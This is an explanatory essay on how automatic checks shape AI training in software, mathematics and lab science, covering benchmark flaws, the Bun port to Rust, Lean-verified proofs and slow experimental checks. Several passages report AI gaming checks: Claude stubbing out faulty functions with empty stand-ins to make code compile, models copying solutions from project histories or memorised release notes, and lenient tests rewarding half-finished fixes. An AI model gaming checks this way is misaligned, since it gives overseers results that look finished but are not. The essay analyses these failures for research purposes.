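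Letting any of the eight dimensions veto a task would be too strict. A long chain of decisions slows learning, but good feedback along the way can compensate, and awkward software can be given a better interface. The case for treating verification and simulability as necessary conditions is much stronger. If a score of 3 or less on verification alone blocked training, at least a quarter of the tasks that pass the gate would drop to zero, raising the share of all tasks at zero from 43.9% to about 58% or more. The cutoff of 3 is arbitrary, but the size of the change shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of rule.

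Mental health counsellors, marriage and family therapists and substance abuse counsellors all score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation on the index, even though the paper uses psychotherapy outcomes as its example of work at the contested end of the verification scale. This is partly because the median is only 28.9, since so many occupations include physical tasks that score zero. Talking to a client can avoid that zero, so a counsellor can score above the median with fairly poor scores on the eight dimensions. Once physical tasks are removed, the median rises to 56.4, and a fully digital occupation with a score of 35 would be far below it.

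Allowing AI judges may also raise the score for counsellors. A developer could train a model on conversations with simulated clients and have a judge score the transcripts against a rubric. The scores would measure whether the conversations looked like good counselling, not whether real clients recovered, which may take months to find out.

### Related indices

The RL Feasibility Index appears to be the only index so far that scores the whole US task list on properties like these. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies, whose measures included exposure, the potential for automation or augmentation, and actual use. Karpathy had argued that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI will automate, but his widely shared ranking of occupations was a quick measure of how digital each job is, according to *How Will AI-driven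 Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's Substack.

The most similar index is in *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), which scores 19,265 tasks by whether the worker produces a first version of something (execution) or judges whether it is correct (evaluation). This differs from checkability, because writing a sonnet and writing a sorting program are both execution, but only the program is easy to test automatically. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores tasks on factors such as tacit knowledge and the abundance of data, and ranks management among the most exposed occupations. The RL Feasibility Index gives executives the lowest score of any seniority level, so managers would draw opposite conclusions from the two indexes.

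### Agreement is not validation

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The occupation scores from each pair of models correlated at 0.965 or above, and the task scores at 0.868 or above. The results therefore don't depend much on which model does the scoring, but the scores could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text could easily share a mistaken idea of what a gas plant operator does. Gan's audit made a more independent comparison, between a model's scores and people's. On a random sample of 200 tasks, the model's execution scores correlated at 0.81 with the average scores of four people who hadn't seen the model's scores, though the people disagreed substantially among themselves.

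The first version of the paper described the rubric as validated against confirmed deployment cases, but the revised version lists validation against observed automation as a next step. The first version also compared the index with job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, occupations one standard deviation higher on the index had 2.9% fewer openings relative to others, though the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.085). Most of the relative decline seemed to come after late 2024, which would fit the spread of reasoning models. But the analysis didn't control for general exposure to language models, which overlaps heavily with the index, so the decline might have nothing to do with how trainable the tasks were.

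Past forecasts give some reason to insist on this step. A prominent study cited by Anthropic identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that exposure scores only partly explain which workers use AI for which tasks. Surveys of current AI use are an imperfect test, though, because people may use AI on a task for reasons unrelated to how the AI was trained.

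A better test would measure whether language models improve faster on tasks with high verification scores than on other tasks where they started at the same level. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) collected workers' ratings of language model output on 12,078 examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks, and researchers could run the test by repeating such ratings for successive models. They could also check whether the average of the eight dimensions predicts improvement better than a rule that gives a task a low overall score whenever its verification score is low.

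## Software: what tests can and cannot check

Computer and mathematical occupations score highest on the RL Feasibility Index, and programming meets most of the conditions that Wei and Karpathy set. A model can write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. The training program replaces the sandbox after each attempt, so one attempt can't affect the next. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects many faulty programs within seconds and points to the faulty line. Tests then check what the program does, and a timer measures how fast it runs.

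Programmers also wrote many of these checks long before anybody wanted to train AI on them. Software teams keep tests to catch later changes that break something, and AI developers can reuse these tests at little cost.

### Turning an old bug fix into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from bugs and feature requests that people had already dealt with. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 12 popular Python projects, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code from before and after each change, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

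The model gets the text of the issue and the old codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, but doesn't see the tests. Its edit must make the failing tests pass, and the tests that passed before, a median of 51 per task, must still pass. Without this second requirement, an edit that fixed the issue but broke another feature could still count as a success. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

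Developers can make training tasks the same way. *SWE-Factory* (2025) automated this and got 269 valid tasks from 671 issues, at an average of $0.045 each. The price is low because somebody had already fixed each bug and written a test for the fix.

### How a wrong program passes

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and there are three tests:

- the median of 3 is 3
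- the median of 1, 2, 3 is 2
- the median of 5, 7, 9 is 7

A model submits this program:

```
def median(numbers):
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

A program meant to find the median of a list returns the middle item without sorting the list first. It passes all three of its tests because every test list is already in order. A fourth test with the list 9, 1, 5 reveals the mistake, since the program returns 1 and the median is 5.

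A programmer who hadn't thought of unsorted lists could still catch the mistake with a property-based check, which generates many random inputs and tests whether a general rule holds. For example, shuffling a list must not change its median. A random shuffle of three different numbers leaves the same number in the middle one time in three, so the chance that ten shuffles all miss the mistake is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000.

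The model might then write a program that sorts the list and takes the middle item. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, although the median is 2.5. Shuffling the list never exposes this error, but negating every number does. The median's sign must change too, so the program should return −3 for the negated list to be consistent, and it returns −2. A program that always returns zero satisfies both rules, so the programmer still needs some ordinary tests with known answers.

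### How a correct program fails

Each SWE-bench problem has tests written to check one particular fix, and other correct fixes can fail them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such cases by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

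In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. One problem required a tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that gave this function any other name failed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was missing from the description. For example, one original fix had resolved three issues, but the description included only the third.

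The first kind of flaw is sometimes easy to detect automatically. *SWE-Factory* separates tests that fail on the old code from tests that can't run on it, for instance because they call a function that doesn't exist yet. It recommends leaving the second group out of benchmarks.

OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model found hard, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The audit could also find few tests that were too lenient, because it didn't examine problems that o3 always passed.

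OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, based on reviews in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

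If models had failed every broken task, the highest possible score would have been about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of them. The engineers named lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model's training data can also contain the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, apparently memorized from the software's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

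Even the program that runs the tests can be wrong. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found a SWE-bench task on which eight agents passed every test, but the platform marked all eight as failures.

### What these errors do to training

Suppose a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, and eight attempts all solve the problem correctly. If none uses that name, all eight fail and the model learns nothing. If one uses it, that attempt gets a weight of +0.875 and the other seven correct solutions get −0.125 each. Training then rewards the model for guessing or remembering what the original programmer wrote.

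Suppose a lenient test passes six of eight attempts, of which five are half-finished fixes and one is complete. Each passing attempt gets +0.25, so the half-finished fixes together get five times as much weight as the complete one, and the model will probably produce more of them. Adding tests removes this error but can cause correct fixes to be rejected, because each new test may require something the task never specified.

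### The Bun port

A port of the software tool Bun in May 2026 shows what a good existing test suite makes possible. Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) offers some outside confirmation that the port works in practice. He inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found strong signs that it was running the new version.

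Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun itself runs, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. On one platform they made 1,386,826 individual comparisons between expected and actual results. Sumner used several other checks as well:

1. Two further instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the first instance's reasoning, and had instructions to find faults.
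2. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 instances of Claude then worked through.
3. The full test suite ran on six platforms. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.
4. Sumner read much of the code beside the original and confirmed that the tests were running and that nothing had skipped them.

The compiler alone would have been a poor check. When the goal was to make the code compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the instructions. The reviewers also caught a memory error in code that had compiled cleanly.

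Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed, but the suite evidently missed 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did). He lists them, and all have since been fixed. In one, the port lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. In another, Rust left a line of code out of the released version but kept it in the version developers use for debugging.

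Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, but the port was an unusually favourable case. The old version already defined what the new one should do, and the team had built up the tests over about five years. A company with a large program and few tests would have to write them first, and one starting a new product would have no old version to compare it with.

### Formal verification

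Formal verification covers every possible input to a program, not only the ones that somebody tests. The programmer writes a specification in logic, which states what must be true of the output whenever the input meets certain conditions. A verification tool turns the program and the specification into formulas and tries to prove that the program always meets the specification. For a loop, the tool usually needs an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. A model can propose invariants and keep trying until the proof succeeds, so the method suits reinforcement learning.

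The hard part is writing the right specification. A reasonable attempt for the median is that at least half of the numbers must be no larger than the result, and at least half no smaller. This rules out the program that doesn't sort the list and the one that always returns zero. But a program that returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 satisfies it, since three of the numbers are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller. The tool would correctly prove that this program meets the specification, even though the median is 2.5. The specification also has to define what happens with an empty list.

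A large program involves thousands of such decisions, and many of them are accidental. The old version of Bun ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, while the Rust version crashed until the team restored the old behaviour. Someone writing a specification from scratch could easily have overlooked this case or chosen an error message instead. A model that writes both the specification and the program can also get a perfect score by proving something trivial.

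Some specifications are the same for every program, and checking code against them takes much less work. The Rust compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it or releases it twice, and Sumner chose Rust largely for this reason. About 4% of the ported code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't fully guarantee that these errors are absent.

### Which software work has good checks

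Ports, bug fixes and performance tuning are the easiest kinds of software work to check. Testers can compare a port with the old program, and they can check a bug fix by trying to reproduce the original failure. Checking performance tuning requires a timer, plus tests to make sure the program didn't become faster by skipping work.

Models still fail many of these tasks. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports an experiment in which the news site VentureBeat planted five problems in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three attempts at each problem. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts. No model solved the case in which two bugs hid each other. It is hard to learn from such a case by trial and error, because fixing one bug may bring no visible improvement. Specific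 Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private company code, so models can't have seen the solutions online. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, though on only ten tasks.

New features are harder to check because a request rarely states everything the user wants. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) describes a benchmark by researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities, with 273 tasks based on real sessions in which users struggled with AI tools. Experts wrote 2,331 hidden criteria. The checking system tests the changed application in a browser and reviews its code, and a separate verifier looks for features that only appear to exist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the criteria on average but completed only 26.4% of the tasks. A developer could use either measure as a reward, and using the share of criteria met would give a model credit for partial progress.

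Some newer benchmarks also check how a model got its result. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* does this on FrontierCode, one of its component tests. It gives an otherwise passing attempt a score of zero if a rule-based scanner and an AI judge find that the model looked up the solution. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 percentage points of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra on Cognition's own version of FrontierCode, at about a fifth of the cost.

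In security, attacking is much easier to check than defending. Running an attack in a sandbox shows whether it works, but a program that has survived every attack so far may still have a flaw. Most of the reported successes are in attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Defenders can use the same check by attacking their own software. Bun's team continuously runs its parsers, which read code and data files, on generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

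Architecture and maintainability have no comparable check. It may take years to find out whether a design makes future changes easier, and maintainers can refuse a patch that passes every test. The Arena leaderboard ranks models on web interfaces by blind human votes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 first in late November with 1,824 points, five more than Claude Opus 5.5, a difference within the margin of error. Voters can judge how a page looks and responds, but the score doesn't measure how easily another programmer could modify the code. Sumner dealt with maintainability by keeping the Rust code close to the Zig original, so that his team would still recognize it.

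Choosing what to build is harder still to check. The tests could show that the Rust version behaved like the old one, but Sumner had to decide for himself that a port was a better use of the team's time than fixing memory bugs one by one. Checking whether he was right would require comparing the port with a version of Bun that had stayed in Zig.

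## Mathematics: machine-checked proofs and graded written proofs

Formal verification suits mathematics better than software, mainly because a theorem is usually easier to specify than a program. The Riemann Hypothesis, for example, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, takes only a few lines to state.

Developers can reward a model's mathematical work by comparing its final answer with a key, running a formal proof through a proof checker, or having a person or an AI model grade a written proof.

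### Matching a final answer

A program that compares answers with a key checks only the final answer. A model asked to simplify 16/64 might cancel the two sixes and answer 1/4. The answer is right but the method is invalid, since it also turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. The program still passes the attempt, and training makes every step in it more likely.

Over many problems this partly corrects itself, because a bad method usually gives more wrong answers than a good one. But some unsound methods nearly always give the right answer, such as working out a few small cases and guessing the pattern without proving it. This works in a competition that asks only for a number, but not when the problem states the result and asks for a proof. Much of research mathematics is of the latter kind, so an answer key can't check it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek's later work on proofs, aims to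 overcome these limits of final-answer rewards.

Even so, answer matching works on very hard problems if the answers are hard to guess. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, is built this way. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, meaning the best models had solved nearly all of it. Three months earlier, it had published a correction addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly fails the check.

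Epoch also tests models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which have no answer key. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

### Checking a formal proof step by step

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short example of a true claim with a wrong proof. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are nonnegative for such x. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but the factorization gives −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

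A formal check of this claim in Lean would go roughly as follows:

1. A person or a model translates the claim. Lean now has a real number x, the assumption −1 ≤ x, and the goal 0 ≤ x³ − x² − x + 1.
2. The model proposes a step, such as replacing the polynomial with (x − 1)(x + 1)². The two expressions aren't equal, so Lean reports an error.
3. The model tries (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead. Lean accepts this and displays what is left to prove.
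4. The model adds that a square is never negative, and that x + 1 isn't negative either because of the assumption. The product is therefore nonnegative, and no goals remain.
5. Lean assembles the steps into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it against basic rules of logic.

The model gets a reward only if the kernel accepts the proof. The kernel checks every step, so it doesn't matter how the model found the steps or whether the routines that helped were reliable. The kernel can have bugs too, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

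*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from this kind of reward. Its design follows AlphaZero, the company's game-playing program, with proof steps in place of moves. A language model first translated about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them variants of the same problem. AlphaProof then learned by searching for proofs of these statements. For each of the hardest competition problems, it also generated millions of variants and trained on them. Some variants will be easy enough to solve, so the system can keep learning even when every attempt at the original problem fails.

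At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that this matched a silver medallist's score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system ran for days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Later provers were faster. According to Lean's project news for January 2026, AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, solved 8 of 12 problems during the Putnam, a competition for university students.

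### The Riemann proof

The strongest formal result of 2026 is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Lean checked the finished proof here, whereas for AlphaProof it also supplied the training reward.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of formalized mathematics.) Their statement describes four separate checks:

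1. The hypothesis as written in Lean has to mean what mathematicians mean by it. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one under the same name. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's version.
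4. The proof has to be valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. They ran on an inert export, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one independent checker took only about 28 minutes to run and another about 3. It adds that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so the result itself was not a hidden assumption.

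Formal checking works only for mathematics that can be stated in Lean, and some fields have had few of their basic definitions available there. In November 2026, Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, in roughly 16 million lines. One of the company's researchers had described algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. A prover working in a field without these basic definitions would first have to write them, and each one could contain a translation error.

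### When the translation is wrong

The kernel certifies the formal statement, whatever its author meant by it. Consider the twin prime conjecture, which says that however far one counts, there is always a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here are a correct Lean version and a faulty one:

```
correct:  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
faulty:   ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p → Nat.Prime (p + 2)
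```

They differ by one symbol. The correct version requires that p *and* p + 2 are prime, while the faulty one requires that *if* p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Any p that isn't prime satisfies the faulty version automatically. The number 4(n + 1) is always larger than n and never prime, so the faulty version has a one-line proof. The kernel would correctly accept it, but the proof would have nothing to do with twin primes.

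Such mistakes do limited harm in training, but they are much more serious when somebody announces a result. A mistranslated statement is still a well-defined problem, and the kernel still checks proofs of it correctly, so a prover can learn something from solving it. If too many of the statements become trivial, the main harm is that the prover wastes practice on them.

A translation can also preserve the theorem but change the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave a chatbot the incorrect argument about the polynomial and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot found the right factorization and returned a valid proof, which did not reveal the mistake in the original. Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the most famous AI proof of the time.

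OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's proof concludes that they can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof and that another model then spent 17 hours formalizing it in Lean. OpenAI released a written paper and the Lean proof.

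The written proof and the Lean code don't match. In one estimate, the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check it by hand.

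The same paper proves that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, which rules out a perfect automatic translator. In practice, this limit matters more for whole papers than for single theorems, because an expert can often compare one formal statement with one sentence, as happened with the Riemann Hypothesis.

Even a faithful statement may be weaker than the problem people believe its proof solves. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, and described this as part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician and severe critic of the whole episode, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description excludes such a weak existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, which OpenAI's doesn't.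 By his account in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists reviewing the result have mainly checked that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, which wouldn't answer this objection.

### Grading written proofs

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They kept to the contestants' time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. The competition's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

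Neither company explained its training in detail, but DeepSeek described a method of its own four months later in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It trains a language model to replace the human grader:

1. Experts score a set of model-written proofs of competition problems. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound argument with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0.
2. A grader model reads each proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance from the expert's score, so answering 0.5 when the expert gave 0 earns 0.5.
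3. A second check examines the grader's criticisms. Without it, a grader could score a bad proof correctly while complaining about errors that aren't there. The check judges whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score, and the grader's reward shrinks if they don't.
4. A prover writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. The grader's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%.

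A prover scores 0 for a fatally flawed proof that it rates as perfect, and up to 0.24 if it reports the flaw. A valid proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The scoring therefore rewards the prover for finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader must improve too. DeepSeek has the grader read the same proof many times and runs the second check on any faults it reports. The results become new training labels for the grader, without further work from experts. By DeepSeek's account, the finished system also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The system used a great deal of computing on each problem because it wrote, graded and revised many candidate proofs.

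The second check can prevent false fails by dismissing faults that don't exist, but if the grader overlooks a real fault, there is no criticism to examine. Repeated reading helps with faults that the grader sometimes catches. If it catches a particular fault 30% of the time, the chance that eight independent readings all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. But unlike the kernel, the grader may never recognize some faults. Those get through every time, and training will favour proofs that contain them.

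A trained grader needs no translation into Lean, so it can cover fields that Lean's library doesn't and judge the argument that a reader will see. In the polynomial example, a competent grader would reject the wrong proof, whereas the chatbot that translated it into Lean replaced it with a correct one.

### Whether Olympiad proofs are hard to verify

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described the company's 2025 Olympiad result as progress on hard-to-verify tasks, because the proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade. This mattered to people outside mathematics because, if reinforcement learning had begun to work without a cheap automatic check, it might soon work for other jobs that lack one.

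Critics replied that a proof is about as verifiable as written work can be. In principle, anyone can translate it into a formal language and run a checker, and AlphaProof had already come close to a gold medal that way. They suggested that the model may have learned an internal proof checker, which would be of little use in messy real-world situations. They also noted that no one could assess OpenAI's claim that its method was general without knowing what it had trained the model on.

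Brown's description is reasonable if he is comparing proofs with numerical answers, which a program can mark instantly. Written proofs meet Wei's condition of objective truth but not his condition of speed, and much professional work meets neither. DeepSeek's method depends on proofs meeting the first condition. Its grader started from expert scores, which make good training data because competent mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing on whether a proof works. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can work with slow checks, but only weak evidence that it can work on tasks where experts disagree.

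### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000. According to the same paper, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

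OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair the proof. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the sign error.

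More errors are likely, because OpenAI selected these results from a much larger number of attempts. If a check accepted every correct result and only 1% of incorrect ones, and 372 of 4,000 attempts passed, about 335 of those would be right and 37, or a tenth, would be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs without Lean verification will have errors, possibly serious ones.

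Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Imperial College mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warned on 12 November that AI-written Lean code needs four tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet done these systematically for OpenAI's release. The Riemann proof passed the same tests nine days later, but a whole community was paying attention to that proof, and experts had vetted its statement long before. For OpenAI's release, somebody would have to compare around 156 formal statements (42% of 372) with the problems they are meant to express.

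OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent is also unconfirmed. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat it as unverified until they can repeat it with the model.

### What each reward buys

Answer matching is the easiest way to give a model a lot of practice, and it evidently builds real skill, but it doesn't teach the model to justify its answers. A formal proof takes more work, because someone has to translate the problem and the model has to spell out every step, but people can then accept a proof that none of them could read. Graded proofs cover the most mathematics and can reward clarity as well as correctness, but some errors go unnoticed. A developer can combine these methods, for instance by using graders to train on many fields and Lean to confirm the most important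 results.

None of these rewards measures whether a theorem is new or worth proving. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. Any of the three checks could have passed those solutions, since the mathematics was presumably right. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Buzzard looked through 30 of the 722 manuscripts in his own area, and only seven seemed relevant to him. Lean had verified only one of the 30.

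Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and a correct proof may not show them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from its 166 pages. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) that another of OpenAI's results, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, removed several technical difficulties from his own work. But he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof.

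## Science: when the check is a physical experiment

A computer can check a proof from its text alone, but to check whether a new protein binds to its target, somebody has to make the protein, put the two together and measure the result. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the question meets Wei's condition of objective truth. But making the protein takes time however fast the computers are, and one measurement is rarely enough, because samples vary and a control experiment may show that the protein binds to everything.

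Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that most recent AI-enabled discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly, such as mathematics. Testing a design in a wet lab, where scientists handle physical samples, still takes weeks.

### Verdicts per week

A machine that continuously runs a one-second software test completes 604,800 checks a week. A laboratory that tests one standard plate of 96 samples a week completes 96, which is 6,300 times fewer. At these rates, the 5.3 million checks in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would take the machine about two months and the laboratory about 1,060 years.

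More laboratories would produce more results, but each result would still take a week. DeepSeek's run had 10,400 steps, each starting from the model that the previous step produced. If every step took a week, the run would take 200 years, even with unlimited laboratory space. A developer would use fewer, larger steps, but then there would be fewer chances to update the model and test the updated version.

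The ratio overstates the difference in one respect, because an experiment can return much more than a pass or a fail. For example, it can measure how tightly a protein binds or the amounts of hundreds of substances in a cell.

### One drug candidate, five checks

One example is a small protein meant to block TNFα, a signalling protein that triggers inflammation. The drug Humira works by blocking TNFα. The candidate protein has to pass a series of checks. The delays and costs below are rough orders of magnitude.

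| Check | Delay | Cost per candidate | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed binding score | Minutes | A few dollars or less | A program predicts that the protein fits TNFα |
| Binding assay | Weeks | Hundreds of dollars | The protein sticks to TNFα in a laboratory sample |
| Cell tests | Weeks | Thousands of dollars | It blocks the signal in living cells without killing them |
| Animal tests | Months | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | It reaches the right tissue and works in an animal |
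| Human trials | Years | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Patients do better than similar patients who didn't get it |

Each check comes closer to showing whether the drug helps patients. A protein can stick to TNFα at a spot where it doesn't block the signal. It can work in cells but disappear from the bloodstream within an hour, or work in mice but fail in people. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, even though they passed all the earlier checks.

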